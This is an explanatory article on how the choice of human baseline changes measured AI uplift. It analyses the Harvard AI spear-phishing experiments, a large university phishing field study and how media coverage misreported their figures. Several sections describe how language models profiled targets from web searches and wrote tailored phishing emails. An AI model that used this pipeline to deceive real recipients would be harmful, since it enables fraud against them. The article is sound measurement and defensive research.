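# Choosing the human baseline in studies of AI persuasion, deception and uplift

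## What a baseline is and how it changes a measured effect

In research on AI risks, a baseline is the condition against which researchers compare an AI system or the people using one. It might be a generic mass email, a professional who writes fake phishing emails (deceptive messages used for fraud) to test a company's defences, or a student with a search engine. Uplift is the change in an outcome that the AI causes relative to that baseline. The outcome can be almost anything countable, such as clicks on the link in a test phishing email or correct steps in a laboratory protocol.

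AI companies, government institutes and universities run these studies mostly on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results increasingly inform decisions about release and regulation, but researchers disagree on what to compare the AI with. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running one. Some studies limited the control group to basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee mentioned Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so researchers measuring Copilot's effect must first decide whether the control group should have autocomplete.

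### The formula

Write Y(AI) for the outcome with AI and Y(b) for the outcome under some baseline b. The uplift against b is then

U(b) = Y(AI) − Y(b)

Despite the name, this number can be zero or negative. Now suppose a researcher keeps the AI result and swaps baseline b for another baseline, c. Subtracting one uplift from the other gives

U(b) − U(c) = Y(c) − Y(b)

Y(AI) cancels out, so changing the baseline changes the measured uplift by exactly the gap between the two baselines, however well or badly the AI performs. A company that wants a small uplift can pick a strong baseline, and a campaigner who wants a large one can pick a weak baseline, without falsifying anything.

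Y(AI) cancels only if it is the same in both comparisons, which requires the same AI, the same task and the same kind of participants. Two separate studies rarely share all three. If one finds a large uplift and the other finds none, the difference may come from the baselines, the models or the participants.

### The usual baselines

A generic message is one untailored text sent to many recipients, such as a fake parcel notice. It costs almost nothing to send, and most people ignore it. If an AI writes a separate message for each recipient and outperforms the generic one, the measured uplift includes the effect of tailoring, and a human who tailored the messages might have done just as well. This baseline is useful for estimating what attackers who now send mass emails would gain by switching to AI, but it cannot isolate what the AI contributes beyond tailoring.

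A skilled human operator is someone with training or experience in the task. In phishing, that means a person who researches a target and then writes a spear phishing email, a deceptive message tailored to its recipient. In persuasion, it might be a political consultant. Comparing AI with a skilled operator shows whether it performs as well as people who are good at the task, but doesn't account for cost unless the researchers measure that too. An AI that equals the operator has an uplift of zero by the formula, yet it may still matter a great deal to a criminal who could never have hired such a person.

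Studies of dangerous skills usually use novices with a search engine as the baseline. A novice has little or no training in the task, though each study sets its own cutoff. Trials put these novices in an internet-only arm, a group that may use search engines and websites but not AI models. Studies use this baseline because much dangerous information is already online, so a model that merely repeats it adds little.

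Persuasion experiments often also include a comparison with no persuader. In an active control, participants do something similar to the treatment but without the persuasion, such as chatting with the AI about a neutral topic. People's answers drift a little from one survey to the next, and the active control lets researchers subtract that drift. The remainder is the full effect of the AI's persuasion, which is usually larger than its advantage over a human. For example, if an AI moves opinion 7 points more than the neutral chat does, and a human persuader moves it 6 points more, the AI's uplift is 7 points against the control and 1 point against the human.

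The right baseline depends on who the researchers are worried about and what that person can already do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with volunteers, makes it a rule that researchers should base their definition of uplift on an explicit model of the risk.

### One AI result, three answers

An invented example shows how much the measured effect can depend on the baseline. Researchers send 1,000 phishing emails written by an AI, each tailored to its recipient, and 240 recipients click the link, a click rate of 24%. The researchers also send 1,000 emails to comparable recipients under each of three baselines.

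| Baseline | Click rate under the baseline | Uplift of the AI emails | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic mass email | 8% | +16 pp | 3.0 |
| Novice with a search engine | 24% | 0 pp | 1.0 |
| Skilled human operator | 32% | −8 pp | 0.75 |

A percentage point (pp) is the unit for the difference between two percentages. An increase from 8% to 24% is 16 percentage points, but it can also be reported as a 200% increase. The risk ratio is one group's success rate divided by the other's, here 24 divided by 8, or 3. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

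With the same 240 clicks, the AI tripled the click rate, made no difference, or did a quarter worse than a professional, depending on the baseline. As the formula predicts, the uplift falls by 24 points from the top row to the bottom one, which is the gap between the generic email and the operator.

### Why ratios swell when the baseline is near zero

The same result can look very different when reported as a difference or as a ratio. If AI emails to a harder target get 40 clicks in 1,000 and the baseline emails get 2, the difference is 3.8 percentage points and the ratio is 20. With a baseline of 20.2%, the same difference gives a ratio of about 1.2.

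Chance makes this worse, because a headline ratio can depend on very few clicks. If two more people out of a thousand had happened to click on the baseline emails, the ratio would have dropped from 20 to 10, while the difference would have dropped only from 3.8 points to 3.6.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring harmful uplift mainly as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. They like this ratio because it has no units, so readers can compare studies of different tasks. When nobody succeeds without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the system has made an incapable person capable. That makes sense if the true success rate without AI is zero, but this is hard to know from a small trial. If a quarter of all novices could do the task unaided,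 a control group of ten would still contain no successes about 6% of the time.

A high baseline also limits how large the ratio can be. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, planning studies to detect a ratio of at least 5. On a pass-or-fail task that more than 20% of people can already pass without AI, the ratio could not reach 5 even if everyone passed with AI. On a scored task, the ratio also depends on where the scale starts. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 10 is a doubling, but if the scale is relabeled 0 to 9, the same answers go from 1 to 3, a tripling.

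Ratios are useful when a difference in percentage points makes a large effect look small. If one in a thousand attempted attacks succeeds without AI and ten in a thousand succeed with it, the difference is only 0.9 percentage points, but there are ten times as many successful attacks, which someone planning a hospital's emergency capacity would want to know. It is sensible to report both rates, because readers can calculate the difference and the ratio from them but can't recover the rates from either one alone.

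### Randomization and uncertainty

These numbers measure the effect of AI only if the groups were alike to begin with. The standard way to make them alike is randomization, in which chance decides who gets the AI, or who receives the AI's emails, so that the groups differ on average only in that respect. If participants chose for themselves, the keener or more technically able ones might pick the AI, and their ability would be mistaken for uplift. Testing the same people before and after they get access is a weaker substitute, since they may improve with practice. Some researchers also call that earlier test a "baseline", as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out.

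Even with randomization, a second run of the study would give slightly different numbers. A 95% confidence interval expresses this variation as a range around the estimate, calculated so that about 95 of every 100 repetitions would produce a range containing the true value. For the comparison with the generic email in the table, the interval runs from roughly 13 to 19 percentage points. This is well above zero, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gain.

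In the row that shows parity, the interval reaches about 4 points either side of zero with 1,000 emails in each group. With 100 in each group, it would reach about 12 points either side, and an AI that was clearly better or clearly worse could easily have produced the same result. A study that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance the largest gap they would consider unimportant and conclude that two conditions are equal only if the data rule out a larger one.

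### Replacing a person or helping one

In a replacement comparison, AI does the task in place of a human, as in the phishing example, where the AI wrote the emails by itself. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers need to collect and report human performance far more rigorously if they want to compare it with a model's.

Most trials of dangerous skills instead make an assistance comparison, in which people with AI and similar people without it attempt the same task. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* uses this design, with participants at several skill levels, half of whom are given AI tools. Y(AI) now depends on both the person and the model, so changing the participants changes both terms of the formula. An expert may get more out of a model than a novice does, but may also need it less.

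The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A model might write a laboratory protocol as good as an expert's, but a novice couldn't carry it out because the hard part is the manual skill. The model would match the expert in a replacement comparison but add little in an assistance comparison. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to include three conditions: people alone with their ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. If the people with AI do no better than the AI alone, they may only have been passing on its output.

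It is easy to compare LLMs with experts and then draw a conclusion about uplift, as an early project at the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) did. Security specialists at the firm Trail of Bits split a cyberattack into separate tasks and scored LLMs on each against the performance of experts. The conclusion was that LLMs might increase novices' capability on a limited number of tasks. The institute acknowledged that the findings rested on expert judgement and that it had no baseline of people working without an LLM. The conclusion is therefore a reasonable guess by specialists rather than a measurement of uplift.

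### Four organizations, several meanings

"Uplift" covers both designs in ordinary use, and the organizations that use it most have other disagreements about it. *Principles and Guidelines* compares four of them. RAND, a US research organization, has the broadest usage. In RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) uplift covers any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI, whether the task is harmful or not. (GPAI is general-purpose AI.)

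The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, initially used a narrower definition of uplift. Its 2024 definition was about bad actors using AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. The institute has since used a broader definition that doesn't specify bad actors. *Long-Form Tasks*, written for the institute by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes an uplift study as a test of how much AI improves a user's performance, with a control group that has only the internet. Its worked example is the genetic engineering of a petunia.

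Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the word "uplift" mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, according to *Principles and Guidelines*, gives no methodological definition of it. It has reported uplift as ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Readers cannot convert these ratios into differences in points without the control group's scores.

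*Principles and Guidelines* wrongly states that OpenAI uses "uplift" for improvements from one model version to the next, and not for changes in human performance. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) uses the word for the latter. The company randomly assigned biology experts and students to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus GPT-4, and reported uplift as the difference in mean score on a ten-point scale. The difference was 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, and neither was statistically significant. The 0.88 can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's 2.53, because the first is a difference and the second is a ratio.

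*Principles and Guidelines* prefers "treatment effect" to "uplift" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer for the same reason, since some studies find that AI does not help. The AI Safety Institute warned in 2024 that LLMs are often wrong and may leave a novice less capable than before. Still, the term remains in use, and it does little harm as long as researchers name the baseline and allow for negative uplift.

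Official definitions often describe the baseline only loosely. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, refers to a "status quo", such as an internet search. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its threshold at material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", which leaves unclear whether last year's free chatbot counts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more exact. Its threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

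## The Harvard phishing experiment: 4.5 times better, or no better

One of the best-known figures on AI phishing comes from an experiment with 101 people, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Three of the five authors worked at the Harvard Kennedy School. The team compared emails that an AI had researched and written by itself with a generic phishing email, an email by human experts, and AI emails that a person could correct before sending. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, February 2026), reports the same click rates and describes more fully how the team made the emails.

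The researchers recruited participants with flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their university and field of work when they signed up. They expected targeted marketing emails and learned only afterwards that the emails were phishing tests. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 25. Anyone who clicked the link landed on a harmless survey.

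For the AI emails, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each participant and compiled a profile of the person's interests, projects and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email to fit the profile. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful, and 4% described the wrong person. The researchers changed the text of about half the emails in the group with human edits, mostly by a word or two.

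| Group | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic email | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert email | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Automated AI emails | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI emails with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The counts follow from the published percentages. Human editing made no visible difference, since both AI groups produced 14 clicks.

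### Two baselines, two answers

The automated AI had an uplift of 42 percentage points over the generic email and got about 4.5 times as many clicks ("350% better" in the preprint). Its uplift over the human experts was zero. Heiding and colleagues reported both results openly, in one sentence of their abstract.

The human experts, working without AI, also got about 4.5 times as many clicks as the generic email. The ratio therefore measures how much better a well-targeted email did than a generic one, not what AI adds to phishing in general. In this experiment, both people and AI could write well-targeted emails.

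The ratio is also imprecise, because the generic email got only three clicks. One more click would have made the ratio 3.5, and one fewer would have made it 7. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 14. The interval for the difference in click rates runs from about 20 to 65 percentage points. The AI emails therefore almost certainly beat this generic email, but 4.5 is only a rough estimate of how much better they did.

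### How the researchers made the generic email

The researchers started from real spam in their own inboxes. Some email clients blocked it, so they gradually made the text less suspicious until every client they tested let it through. The final version advertised a research workshop, so it was slightly targeted, since everyone in the group had some connection to a university. Heiding and colleagues say they expected fewer than 5% of recipients to click, based on earlier research, and were surprised that 12% did.

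This makes the baseline stronger than ordinary mass phishing in some ways. Filters stop many real mass phishing emails before anyone reads them, and those emails go to a mixed crowd rather than a group of academics. Real mass phishing would probably do worse than 12% per email sent, and the AI's advantage might be greater than 4.5 to 1.

The baseline was weak in other ways. The workshop in the generic email cost up to $320, while the expert email offered places on research projects and the published example of an AI email proposed a collaboration. The generic email also seems to have been out of date. The printed version listed a start date in February 2024, but the expert email listed an application deadline in November 2024. If the researchers sent both at the same time, the control group was invited to a workshop that had started nine months earlier.

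The 42-point gap therefore combines the effects of the offer, the tailoring, the AI's writing and possibly the date. An untailored AI email with a more attractive offer might have closed much of the gap, but the experiment had no such group.

Participants' explanations suggest that personalization mattered. About 40% of those who answered in the two AI groups mentioned it as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. These percentages are rough because the researchers classified the answers together rather than independently.

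*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) took it as established that personalized phishing generally works better than untargeted phishing, so it compared AI-written spear phishing with real spear phishing from a collection of reported attacks. Both kinds of email are tailored, which makes this a better baseline for isolating the AI's contribution. But the study asked people how suspicious the emails seemed and did not count clicks, so its results can't replace the Harvard ones.

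### How they made the expert email

The researchers wrote a single email and sent it to everyone in the "human expert" group, so the label does not mean that a professional studied each target and wrote to them individually. They relied on established principles of influence, such as authority and scarcity, and on the V-Triad, a set of guidelines for making phishing emails credible and relevant to the recipient. One of the researchers, Arun Vishwanath, had set out the V-Triad in a book on phishing.

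Heiding and colleagues distinguish three levels of personalization: little or none, semi-personalized (the sender knows where someone works or what they study) and hyper-personalized (the sender knows their latest projects and collaborators). They acknowledge that the expert email was semi-personalized and the AI emails were hyper-personalized. The comparison therefore changed both the writer and the amount of information the writer used.

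Two explanations fit the tie. The AI may write less persuasively than the experts but have made up for it with detailed profiles. Or the profiles may have added little, because an invitation to join a research project suits almost anyone at a university, and the AI wrote about as well as the experts. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to give the experts the AI's profiles or limit the AI to what the experts knew.

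The researchers did tailor emails by hand for four targets, to time the work. Gathering the information took about 23 minutes per person and writing the email about 10. They reported only the times for these emails, not click rates, so the experiment has no result for a human who fully tailors each message. A separate university field experiment, covered in the next section, included such emails.

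In 11 of the 24 emails in the expert group, a formatting error extended the link from a few words to all the remaining text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. If the error attracted clicks, the proper expert baseline was lower and the AI was ahead by about 15 points. But with groups this small, the difference between the faulty and the correct emails could easily be chance. The paper also suggests that a visible mistake may have made the email seem more human, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

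### What a tie between 50 people can show

The click rates of the automated AI and the experts differ by 0.3 percentage points. The uncertainty around that difference is much larger. Its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment, is

√(0.538 × 0.462 / 26 + 0.542 × 0.458 / 24) ≈ 0.141

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 28 points either way. The data are equally compatible with an AI that gets 65% where experts get 45% and with the reverse, a difference that would matter a great deal to an attacker.

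The researchers calculated in advance that they needed 100 to 125 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a large effect. That number was sensible for comparing a tailored email with spam, but far too small for comparing AI with experts. With groups of 25, the true gap would have to be around 35 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even narrowing the confidence interval for the gap to 10 points either way would take about 190 people in each group.

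The tie is hard to reconcile with an AI that falls 40 points short of this expert email, which is roughly how far short GPT-4 fell in the team's previous experiment. "On par" is a fair description of the clicks the team counted. But the data don't support their broader conclusion that frontier models "now perform on par with human experts", because the interval is wide and the experts sent everyone the same email.

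### Did AI catch up, or did the human baseline fall?

The authors base their claim of rapid improvement on an earlier experiment, reported in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*. In the summer of 2023, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent emails to 112 people, recruited in much the same way as in the later one. The emails to all four groups offered a gift card for a coffee chain.

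The control group received an existing phishing email aimed at the chain's customers. GPT-4 wrote the AI email from a short request and didn't name the recipients' university. The experts wrote theirs by hand using the V-Triad guidelines, and included a logo, a button, the recipient's name and the university. For the combined email, they used the same guidelines to steer GPT-4 through several attempts, then added a logo.

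The published results are ranges because only 77 of the 112 participants replied to the follow-up and claimed their reward. The lower figure in each range includes all participants, while the higher one excludes those who neither clicked nor answered the final survey, on the grounds that they may never have seen the email.

| Email | 2023, everyone | 2023, active participants | 2024, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
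| Generic | 19% | 28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30% | 44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69% | 79% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43% | 81% | 56% |

Leaving out inactive people can only raise a click rate, since anyone who clicks counts as active. It can also change the ranking. With everyone included, the combined email in 2023 did much worse than the experts' email, but among active participants it did slightly better. Only 60 of the 101 participants in the 2024 experiment showed signs of activity, and Heiding and colleagues note that the true click rates may therefore be higher than the published ones. The first and third columns of the table are the ones to compare, because they treat inactive people the same way.

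On those figures, AI went from 39 points behind the experts to level with them. Its click rate rose by 24 points and the experts' rate fell by 15, so more than a third of the narrowing of the gap came from a lower human baseline. The experts' rate presumably fell because the study changed, not because phishing experts got worse at their work in a year. Their 2023 email was a branded gift-card offer, and their 2024 email was a plain invitation. In 2023 the researchers also sent the email again to people in every group who hadn't clicked, and they describe no second round in 2024.

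Even the 24-point rise is not due to better models alone. In 2023 the AI wrote one email for everyone from a brief request, while in 2024 it had a profile of each person and long instructions that included the experts' own persuasion techniques. The combined email from 2023, for which people also supplied the technique, may be a fairer comparison. Its rate was 43%, only 11 points below the 54% of 2024, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size in groups this small.

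The second piece of evidence is the authors' own ratings of the AI emails. They would have left 71% of the 2024 emails unchanged, compared with 25% in 2023. These ratings bear more directly on the quality of the writing, but the raters knew which emails came from the AI and were looking at quite different tasks. All the 2023 percentages are multiples of 25, which suggests they come from as few as four emails.

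Models very likely improved at phishing between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the automated web research was new in the team's experiments. But the two experiments used different offers, instructions and human baselines, so they can't show how fast the models improved. The preprint nevertheless extends a straight line between the two results to 2025 and predicts from it that AI will soon overtake human experts. The line is poor evidence for that prediction, whether or not the prediction turned out to be right.

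### The 50-fold profit estimate

If AI emails get about as many clicks as an expert's, their advantage must be lower cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They calculate profit by multiplying the click rate by the chance that a click leads to money and by the amount gained, then subtracting the costs, including the value of the attacker's time.

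Only the click rates come from the experiment. The authors use an industry estimate of $136 for the gain from a successful attack. They had no good data on how often a click leads to money, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate marketing: 0.6% for real estate, 2.35% for the median industry and 7.9% for food and beverages. Running the AI costs four cents per email. They value an hour of the attacker's time at the average US wage of $34.55 or at a lower foreign wage.

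At the median conversion rate, an AI email brings in about $1.72 on average and an expert email about $1.73, so the difference in profit comes almost entirely from the time each email takes. The paper counts 1 minute for an automated AI email and 30 minutes for an expert email. At US wages, the AI emails make a profit of about $66 an hour, while the expert emails lose about $31 an hour.

But the expert email with the 54% click rate did not take 30 minutes per recipient, because the authors wrote it once and sent it to 24 people. The model combines the click rate of a shared email with the working time of an individual one. If the 30 minutes are spread over the whole group, the expert's profit is about $48 an hour, not far behind the AI's. The authors rightly point out that a shared email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, but the experiment did not measure the click rate of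 the individually written expert emails whose cost they calculate.

The generic baseline has a similar problem. The model allows 15 minutes for each generic email, although the point of mass phishing is to write one text and send it to as many people as possible. In the 2023 study, Heiding and colleagues assumed 15 minutes for an entire campaign of 112 emails. With that assumption and the later study's 12% click rate, generic phishing would earn roughly $126 an hour at the median conversion rate, more than the model gives for AI. The result therefore depends strongly on the minutes allotted to the baseline, though the $126 estimate is also unrealistic because a real mass campaign would not get a 12% click rate.

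The paper's text does not explain which two numbers produce the factor of 50. The closest match in the preprint is the case with the highest conversion rate and Russian wages, where AI earns $338.60 an hour and the human expert $6.10, a ratio of about 55. The journal version replaces the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour with a global average of $2.25. The ratio is now about 36 at the highest conversion rate and about 82 at the median rate, but the abstract still says "up to 50×". These ratios vary so much because the expert's profit is close to zero. In most of the other cases the expert loses money, so a ratio of profits is meaningless.

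An attacker would also have to build the system first. Heiding and colleagues put this at 260 hours of work, worth $16,120. They calculate that, at low wages, an attacker would need between 2,832 and 45,860 targets to recover the cost, depending on the conversion rate. They leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is. They also warn that the large profits may not last once people and companies adapt.

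The saving in labor is easier to believe than the factor of 50. Researching one person and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the tool did it for a few cents. Only four cases were timed, but the gap is so wide that a larger sample would hardly change the conclusion. For a criminal who wants to send thousands of tailored emails, this saving is a large uplift even if each email is no better than an expert's.

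### From "standard attempts" to "human ones"

Microsoft (2025) brought the figures to a much larger audience in October 2025 with its *Digital Defense Report 2025*. The report's reference list includes the preprint, with a note that AI phishing can be up to 50 times more profitable than "traditional methods". In a short summary of the report, Microsoft describes the 54% click rate of automated AI emails as "a 4.5× increase compared to 12% for standard attempts", without giving the human experts' 54% rate alongside it.

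"Standard attempts" is a reasonable name for the generic email, but the figures surrounding the 54% click rate make the evidence look far larger than it is. The 54% comes from a comparison of 52 people recruited around universities, 17 of whom clicked. Microsoft introduces its report by saying that it processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day and screens 5 billion emails, and the summary puts the click rate next to a statistic on 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts. A reader could easily assume that Microsoft had observed the 54% among its customers.

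News coverage then changed the baseline. The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* continues with "than human ones", although the article quotes Microsoft's wording correctly. Paubox's *Microsoft*, a blog post from an email vendor, describes the 12% as the click rate for messages "written manually". SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* kept closer to the original with "conventional phishing attempts", even though it took the figures from The Register's article on Microsoft's report.

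A person probably did write the original spam, so "human ones" is not literally false. But in the same experiment, people clicked on an email by human experts as often as on the AI's. The change of wording matters to a company that already trains its staff against skilled human phishers and wants to know how much worse AI phishing will be. The company would expect 4.5 times as many clicks from the headline, but the relevant comparison found no difference, give or take 28 points.

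## A university field experiment with four kinds of phishing email

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested phishing emails on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a technical university in Germany, as part of its regular security training. The employees included researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. This field experiment was much larger than the Harvard experiment and, unlike it, included emails that a person had researched and written for each recipient.

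Each email was either generic or tailored to its recipient, and either a person or an AI wrote it. Because the experiment included all four combinations, readers can separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of the writer.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
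| Tailored, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The tailored AI emails got nearly three times as many clicks as the generic AI email, but only about two fifths as many as the emails tailored by a human specialist. Their uplift was 6 to 7 percentage points over the generic emails and −14 points against the specialist's. The specialist's emails got only 24 clicks, but chance is very unlikely to explain the 14-point gap, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 22 points. In their abstract, Czybik and colleagues report only the comparison with the generic emails.

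The published 10.0% is a share of the 3,310 emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. The comparable figure is 10.4% of delivered emails, which the calculations below use unless otherwise noted.

### The specialist and the models

The human specialist was a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, who spent five minutes on research and two minutes on writing for each of 100 randomly chosen employees. The specialist had the same information as the AI and chose from the same invented senders, so little except the writer differed between the two conditions, unlike in the comparison by Heiding and colleagues.

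The seven-minute limit probably lowered the human click rate and made the AI look better by comparison. The Harvard team needed about half an hour to research and write each email by hand, and a patient attacker might take days over an important target. The choice of specialist had the opposite effect, since most criminals lack the expertise of a senior phishing researcher. The study also used only one specialist, and the confidence interval allows for chance differences between recipients but not for the possibility that another specialist would have done much better or worse.

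The AI side was weaker than it could have been because Czybik and colleagues used small open models, which people can run on their own computers. They assumed that an attacker would avoid commercial services to stay secret, and the university's privacy rules also favored local models. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models did. The researchers didn't measure clicks in that trial, but a frontier model would probably have narrowed the gap with the specialist.

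They describe their AI result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with better models, and the human result as an upper bound. The lower bound is reasonable as far as the choice of model goes, but the upper bound doesn't follow, because a better model could beat one person who has seven minutes per email.

The generic human-written email asked people to change their password for the university's file-sharing service, and it closely resembled emails from earlier training exercises. The generic AI email was an invitation to a staff survey, which the researchers picked from three candidates written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o was more capable than the local models that wrote the tailored emails, so the two AI groups differed in model as well as tailoring. This probably makes the gain from tailoring look smaller than it would with the same model throughout.

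All employees received a briefing and training materials a week before the first phishing emails. This presumably reduced clicks in every group, as Czybik and colleagues point out, but its effect on the ratio between groups is harder to predict. If it mainly helped people spot the familiar password email, it lowered the baseline click rate and exaggerated the AI's advantage. Two similar password campaigns at the university in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. Compared with those rates, the tailored AI emails would have been 1.5 to 2 times as effective. This comparison is rough because those campaigns ran in another year and each targeted only part of the staff.

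The researchers also exempted their emails from the university's spam filter. This probably mattered little, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

### Most of the generic emails went to different people

The near-tripling has a more serious problem. Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on 4,010 people, or 52%. The other 3,731 all received generic emails because there was no information to tailor them with. The researchers randomly assigned emails within each of these two populations, but not across them.

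As a result, 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without a public profile, while every tailored email went to someone with one. If people with public profiles are more likely to click on any phishing email, the headline ratio overstates the AI's effect.

Czybik and colleagues anticipated this and sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who had public profiles. Of the 547 who received one, 32 (5.9%) clicked, compared with 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) among people without a profile. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. One possible reason is that people without a profile use their university address less. About 17% of the generic emails to them were undeliverable, compared with 9% for people with profiles.

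The next table compares the tailored AI emails with the two generic emails combined. The last three rows split people with public profiles into thirds by the length of the profile the AI wrote about them.

| Recipients of the generic emails | Tailored AI | Generic | Uplift | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with or without a profile | 10.4% | 3.9% | +6.4 pp | 2.6 |
| Only people with a public profile | 10.4% | 5.9% | +4.5 pp | 1.8 |
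| Short profile | 12.7% | 5.5% | +7.2 pp | 2.3 |
| Medium profile | 12.1% | 6.6% | +5.4 pp | 1.8 |
| Long profile | 6.3% | 5.5% | +0.9 pp | 1.2 |

Among comparable recipients, the AI emails got nearly twice as many clicks per email delivered as the generic ones. The uplift falls from 6.4 to 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 7 points. The 95% interval for the risk ratio is about 1.25 to 2.5. The AI emails therefore very probably did better than the generic ones, but a true tripling would be hard to reconcile with these data. Dividing by emails sent instead of delivered gives a ratio of 1.9, so the choice of denominator hardly matters here.

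The paper also gives a more exact figure of 2.74 for the effect of personalization. This matches the click rate of all tailored emails divided by that of all generic ones, so it includes the specialist's 24 clicks. Leaving out the human emails lowers it to 2.6, and matching the recipients lowers it to 1.8.

Czybik and colleagues say the advantage of the tailored emails is consistent whichever generic email serves as the baseline, but this is less clear in the matched groups. Among people with public profiles, 6.8% clicked on the generic AI email and 4.9% on the generic human email. The click rate for the tailored AI emails was 1.5 times the first figure and 2.1 times the second. The ratio of 1.5 comes closest to isolating the effect of tailoring, because AI wrote both kinds of email. But only 18 people in this group clicked on the generic AI email, and a gap this large would appear about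 6% of the time even if tailoring made no difference.

Matching the recipients also changes the comparison with the specialist. Among people with public profiles, the specialist's emails had a click rate about 18 percentage points higher than the generic ones, and the AI's had a click rate 4.5 points higher. So the AI achieved two fifths of the specialist's click rate but only a quarter of the specialist's gain from tailoring. The two fractions differ because a generic email would have produced more than half of the AI's 10.4% click rate anyway.

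### Why long profiles didn't help

The AI emails did worst with recipients who had long profiles, the people the AI had the most information about. Their click rate was 6.3%, about half the rate for everyone else. That was 0.9 percentage points higher than the rate for the generic emails, with a confidence interval from roughly −3 to +4.5, so the experiment found no clear benefit from tailoring for this third of the recipients.

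The authors suggest that the AI made poor use of the extra information in long profiles. They compared the wording of each profile with that of the resulting email, and found that emails based on long profiles paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details. However, these differences seem too small to have halved the click rate by themselves. The median share of profile words that reappeared in the email was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others. About 70% of the emails based on long profiles had little overlap in theme with the profile, compared with 62% for medium profiles and 65% for short ones.

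The recipients may also have differed. Those with long profiles were probably more often established academics, who already get many unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations, and most of the AI emails offered something similar. Recipients with long profiles do not seem more careful in general, since they clicked on generic emails about as often as others with public profiles (5.5% against 6.0%). But the 5.5% represents only ten clicks, and someone can be wary of conference invitations and still fall for a password email.

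The results for the specialist's emails could help decide between these explanations. If people with long profiles clicked on those emails as often as everyone else, the AI's writing would be at fault. If they clicked on them less often, they are probably just harder to fool with academic invitations. Czybik and colleagues do not break down the 24 clicks on the specialist's emails by profile length, and with about 33 recipients in each third, the answer would be very uncertain anyway.

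A survey experiment supports the idea that the quality of the details matters. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the US to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for them. The emails had four levels of detail, ranging from just the name of the workplace to a coworker and a shared project. With each extra level, people rated the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and the odds that they said they would open the link rose by 28%. From the lowest level to the highest, those odds roughly doubled.

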